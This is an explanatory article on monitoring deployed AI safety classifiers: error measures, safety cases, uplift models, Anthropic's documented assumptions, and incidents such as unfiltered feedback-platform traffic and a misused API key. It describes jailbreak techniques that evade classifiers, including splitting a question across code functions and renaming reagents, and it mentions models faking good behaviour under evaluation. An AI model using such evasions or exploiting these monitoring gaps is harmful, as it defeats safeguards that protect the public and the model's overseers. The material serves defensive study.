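# Keeping AI safety classifiers trustworthy after release: documented assumptions, monitoring and the limits of fixed tests

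## How a safety classifier works and why its errors are hard to see

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or other content as violating or not violating a written policy. Online platforms run such classifiers on what their users post. AI companies run them on what people ask a chatbot and on what it answers, to stop it from helping with things like nerve agents or ransomware. Companies test these classifiers before release, but a classifier that did well on its tests may start to do worse as users change their habits, attackers look for gaps, or the policy or the model behind the chatbot changes. This decline is usually not visible, which follows fairly directly from what a classifier takes as input and what it returns.

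### From policy to score to decision

Building a safety classifier starts with a policy, because the policy defines which answers are correct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work that both do, and benign tasks such as debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology policy as a "constitution", a collection of rules on what to block and what to allow. The company builds training data from those rules and trains the classifier on it.

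The classifier normally outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, which rises as the input looks more like a violation. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. On a platform, a flagged item may go into a queue for a human reviewer, while a request flagged on Fable 5 goes to a less capable model instead.

A classifier can miss an attack while giving a very confident score. A score of 0.99 can be read as a 99% chance of being right only after someone has compared the scores with what actually turned out to be harmful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small public classifier, on 19 bundles of files containing attacks on AI agents. The classifier flagged none of them and gave "harmless" a score of at least 0.991 every time. It did catch three plainly worded attacks that served as a check, but the testers cut each bundle off at 512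 tokens (word fragments), so it may never have seen the malicious part of some of them.

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic used the term "safety margin" for its practice of deliberately having classifiers fire on some requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier. Even retraining can lead to more harmless requests being flagged. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding requests than the old one.

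### Content and conversations, live and afterwards

A content classifier on a platform judges existing content. OpenAI announced a current example, an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026). Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that it examines an image's visual characteristics, rather than matching the image against a database of known ones as older tools do, and returns a risk score that helps reviewers decide what to look at first.

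Misuse classifiers around AI models have a harder task, because the harmful text may not exist yet when the request arrives, and the request may look innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to piece it together. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer found nothing wrong with it. The paper's remedy is a classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes, and can cut the answer off partway.

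Reading everything that closely takes a lot of compute, so the production version works in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange. The probe is a classifier that reuses the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage in a month-long live trial. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because users never learn that their exchange went to the second stage if it passes there.

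All of that has to happen while someone waits. Other classifiers run afterwards, on stored traffic, too late to stop an answer from reaching the user. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explains that these classifiers can be stronger because they are free of the real-time limits on delay and computing power.

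A recent method falls between the two. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude states whether the request looked harmful, in what way, and how urgently a person should review it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the method as passive monitoring, which marks conversations for investigation and leaves blocking to real-time safeguards.

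### The four error measures, on an invented service

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 1 in 10,000 violates its policy. Its classifier flags 95% of the violating exchanges and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| Exchanges per day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

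Prevalence is the share of all items that violate the policy, here 0.01%. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags (950 of 1,000, or 95%), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (49,995 of 9,999,000, or 0.5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy (950 of 50,945, or about 1.9%). So about 98 of every 100 items this classifier flags are harmless, even though its recall and false-positive rate sound excellent.

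Nothing is broken. Harmless exchanges outnumber violating ones by 9,999 to 1, and half a percent of an enormous number is still a large number. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In this formula, precision depends on prevalence, which reflects how users behave. If 1 in 100 exchanges violated the policy, the same classifier would produce 95,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, and its precision would be about 66%. If prevalence stayed at 1 in 10,000 and the false-positive rate fell tenfold to 0.05%, precision would rise to about 16%.

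In tests of OpenAI's image classifier on production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. This figure is a precision, so without knowing how common abuse was among the images, one can't say how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless ones. For the same reason, the 72% is little evidence that this classifier is better than the invented one with a precision of 1.9%.

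Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading at such low prevalence. A classifier that never flags anything would score 99.99%, higher than the invented classifier's 99.5%.

### Where the misses go

The system's logs give an operator only the bottom row of the table above, with 50,945 items flagged and 9,949,055 passed. To find out which flags were right, a person or a stronger model has to label each flagged item by judging whether it violates the policy. At a minute per item, reading one day's flags would take about 850 hours. At least a portion can still be labelled, and the flags are where anyone would naturally look first.

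The passed column combines correct passes and misses, which the system does not distinguish. The 50 misses are among 9.95 million passed exchanges, or about one in 199,000. Someone reading randomly chosen passed exchanges at one a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 400 working days on average to find a single miss.

Users complain when a classifier blocks their harmless requests, but nobody reports the harmful requests it lets through, because a user who wanted help with a weapon and got it has no reason to complain. One harmless user, writing in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, had asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and set off the filter. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

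This lopsidedness probably affects which errors get repaired. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that, in its testing, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. It also said it had verified that the new version would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research content. Cutting false alarms on questions about lab results is plainly a good thing, and the company may well have better numbers internally, but the announcement gave no figure for misses, which are harder for users to notice than false alarms.

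*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal without labels, which typically don't arrive in real time in production. Suppose the invented classifier's recall drops from 95% to 80%. The service now misses 200 violations a day, four times as many as before, but the total number of daily flags falls by only 0.3%, from 50,945 to 50,795. Chance alone would move that total by about 225 in either direction, so nobody watching the flag count would have reason to suspect a problem.

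Reviewing every flag would not be enough to show whether recall had fallen. The reviewers would confirm 800 violations where they used to confirm 950. Recall could have fallen to 80%, or it could equally still be 95%, with only 842 violations attempted that day. The reviewers couldn't tell which, because the number of violations they confirm is recall multiplied by the number attempted, and they know neither.

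An automatic monitor has the same problem. Leong's monitor receives the input text and the classifier's score and internal representation of the text, none of which contains the right answer. In separate tests, he found a cruder silent failure. Some operators use reasoning models as classifiers, and these models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid score in any of 100 attempts. They used up their tokens before answering, and the scoring code turned the empty reply into a default score. If that default is below the threshold, the classifier passes everything and reports no fault.

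Researchers tend to work around the missing column in one of a few ways when they publish figures. One is to report the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% for their production system, which ran alongside live traffic for a month. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, because a classifier that catches nothing can also have a low flag rate.

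Another approach is to compare the classifier with a second one. Zhang and colleagues treated a stronger classifier's flags as correct and report that self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of them, or 94% if only high-priority conversations count, while wrongly flagging 1% of the conversations the stronger classifier had not flagged. These recall figures depend on the stronger classifier's labels, which can be wrong, and they leave out any violation that both models miss. Kumari reports that OpenAI's image classifier would cut the images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system, but this comparison also leaves out abusive images that both systems miss.

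The second instrument, self-assessment, is still useful. The same researchers report that since June 2026 it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Those methods had been running while the misuse went on, and nothing in their output showed that they were missing it.

### What assurance means

Assurance means maintaining justified confidence in a stated claim over time. For the hypothetical service, the claim might be that the classifier flags at least 95% of the violating exchanges in current traffic and no more than 0.5% of the harmless ones. "Our classifier is robust" is too vague because no observation could count against it.

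Many deployed classifiers come with no claims specific enough to check. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, call it an open secret that nobody can say how well platforms' child-safety algorithms work, and report that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they can't evaluate them. They want developers to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's intended use, performance and limitations. OpenAI (2026) published one with its image classifier that explains how to interpret precision in live use.

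Testing before release is only part of the justification. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its largest red-teaming exercise, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards, had used earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and had to meet a lower false-positive target, and the company warned that they might be less robust. Its release candidate blocked 98.3% of one collection of successful jailbreaks and 64.6% of a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Anthropic never aimed for 100% on the public set, which deliberately leaves out the most dangerous questions. Both figures are accurate for their own tests, but neither measures the classifier's recall on what users sent the following month.

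The classifier's own screening results can't justify confidence in it either, because their reliability is in question. A day without flags could mean that nobody attempted anything or that every attempt got past the classifier. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as labels on traffic the classifier passed or attacks by people paid to test it.

Staying confident in the claim means checking after release whether the reasons for it still hold. Anthropic wrote that its argument rested on several assumptions about attackers and defences, and committed to reassessing the argument at least once a year. A safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, is a fuller form of such a document. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, a named officer was to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of the company learning of it.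 On the invented service, the fall in recall from 95% to 80% lets through 150 more violations every day until somebody notices.

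## The assumptions behind a claim that a classifier is good enough

The operator of that service is more likely to notice the drop if the assumptions behind the 95% figure were written down before release. One assumption was that the test items resembled real traffic, and another was that the classifier tested was the one that would run in production. Either can become false while the reported figure stays the same.

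### Claims, evidence, assumptions and promises

A claim is a statement that the operator argues for, such as "the classifier flags at least 95% of the violating exchanges in current traffic". Evidence is an observation that supports the claim, such as a test in which the classifier flagged 1,900 of 2,000 violating items. An assumption is a statement that must be true for the safety case to hold but that the safety case does not prove. In this example, the operator assumes that the 2,000 items resemble what misusers send today, and cannot confirm this from any score on those items.

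Operators also make promises, such as "we will close any known bypass within 30 days". A promise describes what the operator intends to do, so it can't support a claim about recall. It also tends to rest on an assumption, in this case that 30 days is soon enough.

An operator who sees a test score drop knows to check the classifier. A failed assumption does not change the score, and the classifier may be working exactly as before, so someone has to examine the users and attackers instead.

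### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument in full for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on inputs and outputs, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The top claim is that the assistant with these safeguards adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths or dollars.

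The argument supporting that claim is only about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks on an attempt. Based on experts' interpretation of capability tests, the developer claims that the assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping such novices along one known pathway. But Anthropic wrote in its post on Fable 5's biology classifier that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and an argument about novices doesn't apply to them.

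To find out how much the safeguards slow a novice down, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered and how long that takes. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the model would have given without safeguards. The recorded times are informative about real misusers only if several further assumptions hold.

The requests must be representative of what a misuser would ask. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption only with "expert assessment", and they concede that coverage gets difficult when there are many routes to harm. They suggest picking tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that if people can't jailbreak the model for those, they probably can't for the rest.

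The safeguards in the test also have to be a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, meaning no harder to evade. The developer doesn't ban red teamers, since constant bans would waste their time, and instead adds hours to their score for every ban they would have received. It also retrains the test system after every three answered requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner, while the deployed system only retrains every 24 hours. On its face this makes the test system stronger than the real one. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative anyway, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. So quite a lot hangs on the number three. A misuser who could put thirty answers to use in one evening would face weaker protection than the red team did. (Anthropic's red-teaming of larger classifiers than the ones it deployed had a similar problem.)

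The case also assumes that the red team is at least as able as the misusers. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they hold no equity in the company. It gives them whatever a misuser could get, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. This is the best-supported part of the case, but it may be going out of date. In an update to its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission on all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes took weeks to months. If novices can get a comparable system, the results of a skilled human team no longer set an upper limit on what novices can do. It isn't clear whether novices can get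 one, because Anthropic has yet to publish the details. The obvious fix is to give the red team the same tool.

The model must also behave in the test as it does in deployment. This assumption would fail if the model recognised an evaluation and acted differently. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues judged that language models couldn't yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Any claim that relies on this judgement should include its date.

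The remaining claims cover the period after release. The red team keeps working, and the developer uses its results to bound the risk one month ahead. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed T, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within that month. The safety case supports this claim by citing the developer's own policy. A policy is only a promise to act, so a log of how long past repairs took would be much better evidence.

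### From hours of evasion to an estimate of risk

Whether 40 days of extra work is enough to put people off depends on how persistent they are. Clymer and colleagues work this out with what they call an uplift model, where uplift is the extra risk that the assistant adds:

uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant

In each situation,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) is the probability density of the time t that a misuser puts into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over misusers of differing persistence. (The paper prints the unguarded assistant's success curve in the formula for no assistant, which looks like a slip given its own definitions.)

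The safeguards enter the model by stretching time. A novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the novice gets just as far but later, and some novices give up first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 10 attempts a year. With an unguarded assistant, they need 60 answers to reach a 10% chance of success, which takes 20 days at three answers a day. The chance stays at 10% however long they continue. If half of all attempts last at least 20 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. Now suppose the red team finds that getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes 40 extra days, or 60 days in total. If only one attempt in ten lasts that long, the expected number falls to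 0.1 a year. If it would be 0.04 with no assistant, the uplift is 0.06 successes a year, multiplied by the damage each one does. A universal jailbreak that removed the 40-day delay would raise the uplift to 0.46 successes a year.

Most of what goes into such a calculation is judgement:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year (a) | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success (D) | Experts' estimate |
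| How long misusers persist (f) | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and requests per day (Q) | Experts' estimate, drawing on capability tests |
| Time to evade the safeguards (E) | Red-team measurements, with an adjustment for bans and some extrapolation |

The time to evade the safeguards is the only input to the estimate that comes from testing them. The estimate doesn't include the classifier's recall on ordinary traffic, so a drop in recall changes the estimate only if it makes evasion quicker and the red team notices.

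Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false, but think all of them can be made conservative. One is that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant, but take longer. But someone who has some requests blocked might well ask for different things.

To check whether a one-month repair is fast enough, they simulate many attempts that start at random times, with a universal jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards on a chosen day. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, which leaves time for a one-month repair. They say that the month is an arbitrary stand-in and that the simulation is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts fixed after the jailbreak comes out, which seems optimistic because a working jailbreak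 on a public forum might attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

The argument depends most on harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues say a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases open. On a platform that screens for images of child abuse, the harm is complete the day an image is missed, so a grace period there would need a quite different justification.

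### Anthropic's assumptions and what became of them

Anthropic's 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections is a real record of the same kind, but it has no threshold T. Anthropic wrote that nobody can yet ground the risk of AI-assisted weapons in solid statistics, and instead set a qualitative goal of finding the most likely paths to such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way.

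Anthropic assumed that attackers need substantial guidance, meaning dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and that they want the kinds of weapon it focused its classifiers on. It also expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available through a web search on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10.

That is up to 36 to 73 days a year, which is tolerable for a safeguard against weapons of mass destruction only if attackers need weeks of help and the open days are scattered. An average of 1 day in 5 could also mean a single stretch of ten weeks, which might be all the assumed attacker needs. Anthropic considered that a short period of help might be enough. It wrote that its safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, but that it could be less sure of this.

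The company then listed what it would monitor:

- changes in the threat, such as how long an attacker needs access or how many potential attackers there are;
- whether each product surface (each route by which people reach a model) still has its safeguards;
- differences in how well the safeguards work from one surface to another;
- public availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks;
- leaked credentials, especially from customers exempt from the classifiers;
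- dangerous subjects that the classifiers fail to cover;
- signs that a jailbreak is worth more than the bounty pays.

The 30-day deadline for investigation and corrective action applied to a meaningful change in any of these assumptions. The public, redacted version of the report gives no numerical threshold for a meaningful change. Anthropic said that if jailbreaks turned out to be available 1 day in 3, it would very likely notice and could consider costly remedies, but it described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments. The bounty assumption comes closest to a usable test because it compares two dollar amounts. In 2025 the programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000, so a black-market price well above that range would show the bounty had stopped attracting the people it was for.

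Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) revisits the argument nine months later. Anthropic kept the assumption about weeks of guidance and most of the monitoring list. It also still commits to classifiers and access controls at this level whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

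Other parts of the list changed. Anthropic narrowed its focus to chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that a lack of materials limits radiological and nuclear attackers more than a lack of knowledge does. Anthropic previously considered an attacker unlikely to find a private universal jailbreak alone, but now considers this plausible. Within large organisations, exemptions now go to the individual employees who need them. The new list doesn't include the 30-day deadline, but Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, whereas it had promised a yearly reassessment.

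Anthropic also gave less priority to offline monitoring, which it had introduced as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It had planned to check the classifiers' coverage by consulting experts and watching usage patterns, but in 2026 it named experts and internal evaluations as the way to do this. After both changes, less of the evidence comes from live traffic, where the classifiers' misses occur. Self-assessment, which has been finding misuse since June 2026, restores some of that evidence.

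The forecast that a public jailbreak would be available on 1 day in 5 to 10 held up, but only partly for the expected reasons. That share depends on how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each takes to fix. If one appeared every 50 days and took 5 to 10 days to fix, the share would be 1 day in 10 to 1 day in 5. With 30-day fixes, it would be 3 days in 5. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, so the share was zero as far as it could tell. In 2025 it had said that it could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. Fixes that slow will raise the share once somebody posts a jailbreak instead of reporting it.

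Anthropic's threat-intelligence contractors also hadn't found any universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic noted that this could mean there were none, or that the contractors hadn't got into the places where people trade them.

### Tying each assumption to a measurement

A dynamic safety case is meant to make such checks routine. It ties each claim to a safety performance indicator, a quantity that the operator keeps measuring after release. Each indicator has a limit, and if the measurement passes it, the claim no longer counts as supported. The method comes from autonomous vehicles. A carmaker might claim that its car always leaves pedestrians at least a metre and a half of room, and count the breaches per million kilometres. If the count passes the limit, the claim is no longer supported, even if the car hasn't hit anyone.

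The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' case does something similar with a single indicator, the estimated risk, which the red team keeps updating. Separate indicators would also show which assumption failed. They are harder to design for a classifier than for a car, because a car can measure its distance from a pedestrian but a classifier's logs don't record its misses. For many indicators, developers therefore have to measure something closely related to the assumption and hope that the two change together.

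Here is how the invented service might do it for its claim of at least 95% recall and at most 0.5% false positives. The numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | What would falsify it | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test items resemble the violations that users attempt now | Users attempt kinds of violation that the test set lacks | Among violations found by means other than the classifier's flags, the share that fits no test category | Over 10% in a month | Withdraw the 95% figure, add the missing categories and retest within 14 days |
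| The tested classifier scores every exchange | Some route reaches the chatbot without passing the classifier | Exchanges answered, according to billing or computing records, minus exchanges scored | Over 1,000 a day, or any route with no scores | Close the route the same day and check its past traffic |
| Reviewers' labels follow the policy | Careful reviewers often disagree | Disagreements on 500 items a month that two reviewers label separately | Over 25 items (5%) | Clarify the policy, relabel the test set and recompute both error rates |
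| The red team is at least as able as the misusers | Outsiders find a bypass that the red team missed | Working bypasses that outsiders find first | One universal jailbreak, or three narrower ones in a quarter | Block them, teach the red team the method and repeat the exercise |
| An open bypass does little serious harm within 30 days | A misuser could finish a harmful project sooner | Time that testers with an unguarded model need for a harmless stand-in project | Under 60 days | Cut the repair deadline to half the measured time and restrict access during repairs |

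The last assumption could fail even if the classifier and its users don't change. A more capable model behind the chatbot would shorten the project, so the operator should repeat that trial with every new model.

The check on test items is probably the weakest, because it needs violations found without using the classifier. If reviewers looked only at flagged items, they would mostly see the kinds of violation that the classifier already detects, and the test set would seem to cover everything.

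Triggers are hard to choose because a looser one gives fewer false alarms but detects real problems later. If reviewers' true rate of disagreement were 4%, chance alone would push it past the trigger in about one month in ten, so the service should expect roughly one false alarm a year from that indicator. Clymer and colleagues have a similar worry about over-conservative evaluations, which they compare to crying wolf. The operator should set the trigger before the readings come in, because after a bad month it's easy to think of reasons not to count it.

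### Paper safety and the assumption nobody wrote down

Safety engineers were writing safety cases long before AI companies were, and some criticize the AI versions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. British nuclear engineers adopted safety cases in 1965. In the tradition that followed, engineers start a case during design and maintain it until they decommission the system. They list the events that could cause harm, remove or reduce each risk, and record who accepts the risk that remains. AI developers tend to start a safety case once the model exists, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody trusts an aircraft merely because it didn't crash during testing. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety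 case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

Much of this criticism targets earlier papers and only partly fits the case by Clymer and colleagues, whose red team works continuously, but it does apply in two places. First, apart from refusal training, their safety case makes little use of what the developer did while building the model, and they discuss keeping hazardous material out of the training data only in an appendix. Second, Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that rest directly on evidence with no reasoning in between, and several of the claims above rest only on "expert assessment", which leaves critics no written reasoning to check for mistakes. Recording who the experts were, what they looked at and what would change their minds would be a fairly easy fix.

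Feakins and colleagues don't show that fuller safety cases catch more failures. Their example covers two hazardous events and takes its evidence from published research. They also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements.

Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could present one compelling safety case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a misreading of military practice, where evaluation continues until the system leaves service. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks, from the start of development.

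That reply describes good practice, but Greenblatt worries about what people will do when their job is to explain why a system is safe. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gives his worry some support. Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 check the draft against internal records, and the resulting review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and agreed it was fair. In the same edition, it changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said its models may give significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but anyone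 comparing the two editions needs to know that the claim changed.

An assumption that nobody thought of is harder to deal with, because nobody has set an indicator, trigger or response for it. For example, The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

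In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had published a count of the people exempt from its classifiers. It listed up to 10,000 at a life-sciences company, the users of its government product and a few hundred others, but left out the 50,000. Its monitoring list at the time included an inventory of safeguards across surfaces and regular tests of whether its own platform, Amazon's and Google's all blocked the same prompts. Despite both checks, the company had not counted the feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise.

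Anthropic later used another model to review the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that couldn't be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

Feakins and colleagues' method is one way to find such gaps earlier. An engineer would start from a harmful event, such as "the model answers with no classifier in front of it", and then look for every way it could happen. Comparing billing records with classifier scores, as in the table above, might then have exposed the feedback platforms, whereas a monitor that read only the classifier's logs would not have detected the gap. That comparison is easier to think of after the incident, however.

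Another answer is to keep channels open that don't depend on anybody's list, such as outside tips. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models directly. For about two weeks the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then. A deadline for corrective action doesn't limit the delay before a problem is discovered. On the invented service, the lower recall let through 4,500 extra violations in 30 days and about 50,000 in eleven months.

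An operator can also treat each unexpected failure as evidence about how many others remain undiscovered. Anthropic did this in August when it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said that the discovery made other unknown issues of the same kind more likely. An operator could record whether each failure broke a listed assumption or came from something missing from the list. If most came from something missing, a month in which every indicator stays below its trigger is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

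## How much uncertainty a test result carries

The hypothetical service claims a recall of at least 95% because its classifier flagged about 95% of the violating items in a test. Someone reading the figure a year later needs to know exactly what was tested and how far the true recall could be from the reported number.

### What to write down

A recall figure applies to one classifier at one threshold. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers trained several versions of a guard (a safety classifier placed alongside a chatbot) and set the thresholds using a pool of ordinary prompts. One version was trained without ordinary harmless text and gave 7 to 11% of such prompts scores near 1. This pushed its threshold up to 0.9995, where it caught 40% of harmful requests in the main test and 18% of those from an outside source. A reader given only the 40%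 figure could not tell that harmless prompts had raised the threshold so far.

Sometimes the threshold is a rule with several parts. HaloGuard 2.0, a public classifier that scores a chatbot's answer token by token, flags the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) also describes a multilingual version that needs three high tokens in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens, however harmful it is. The record should give the whole rule. If the classifier reuses the guarded model's internal activations, as Anthropic's linear probe does, the record should also give that model's version.

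The record should include a dated copy of the policy rather than just a link, because the linked policy may change later. It should also include where the items came from and who or what labelled them.

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on whether they are counted by prompt, conversation or account, which is easy to forget. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of violating prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and its errors on different prompts are unrelated. If a misuser sends three violating prompts in one conversation, the classifier flags at least one in 99.2% of such conversations and all three in 51.2%. An operator could honestly call any of 80%, 99.2% or 51.2% recall. A harmless conversation of 20 prompts has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag. Counting by account would further raise the chance of at least one flag for both misusers and harmless users.

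Labellers can also judge the wrong part of a conversation. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judgements of 123 people on 350 chatbot conversations. The task was to judge the chatbot's response, but some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely.

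### Sampling error

Suppose the classifier flags 475 of 500 violating prompts. Another 500 prompts from the same source would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval turns this variation into a range for the true recall:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall (0.95), n is the number of violating items (500), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 92.7% to 96.6%. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true recall.

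A score of 95% doesn't establish that a classifier's recall is at least 95%. A larger test with the same score narrows the 95% confidence interval, but catching 1,900 of 2,000 items still gives a range of 94.0% to 95.9%. On a 500-item test, the classifier would have to catch at least 485 items for the lower end to exceed 95%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of test cases. This gives almost the same interval for a score of 475 out of 500, but it fails when the classifier misses nothing, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width.

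A classifier with a perfect test score can still miss violations. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 300 independent items is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% when m is 1%, so a perfect score on 300 items only rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. The usual shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of items. On the invented service, a classifier with a 1% miss rate would let through 10 violations a day.

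Only the unsafe items in a test set count towards the sample size for a miss rate. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 on a public set of 446 responses, of which about 78 were unsafe. The classifier missed five of these, which gives the reported miss rate of 6.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2.8% to 14.1%.

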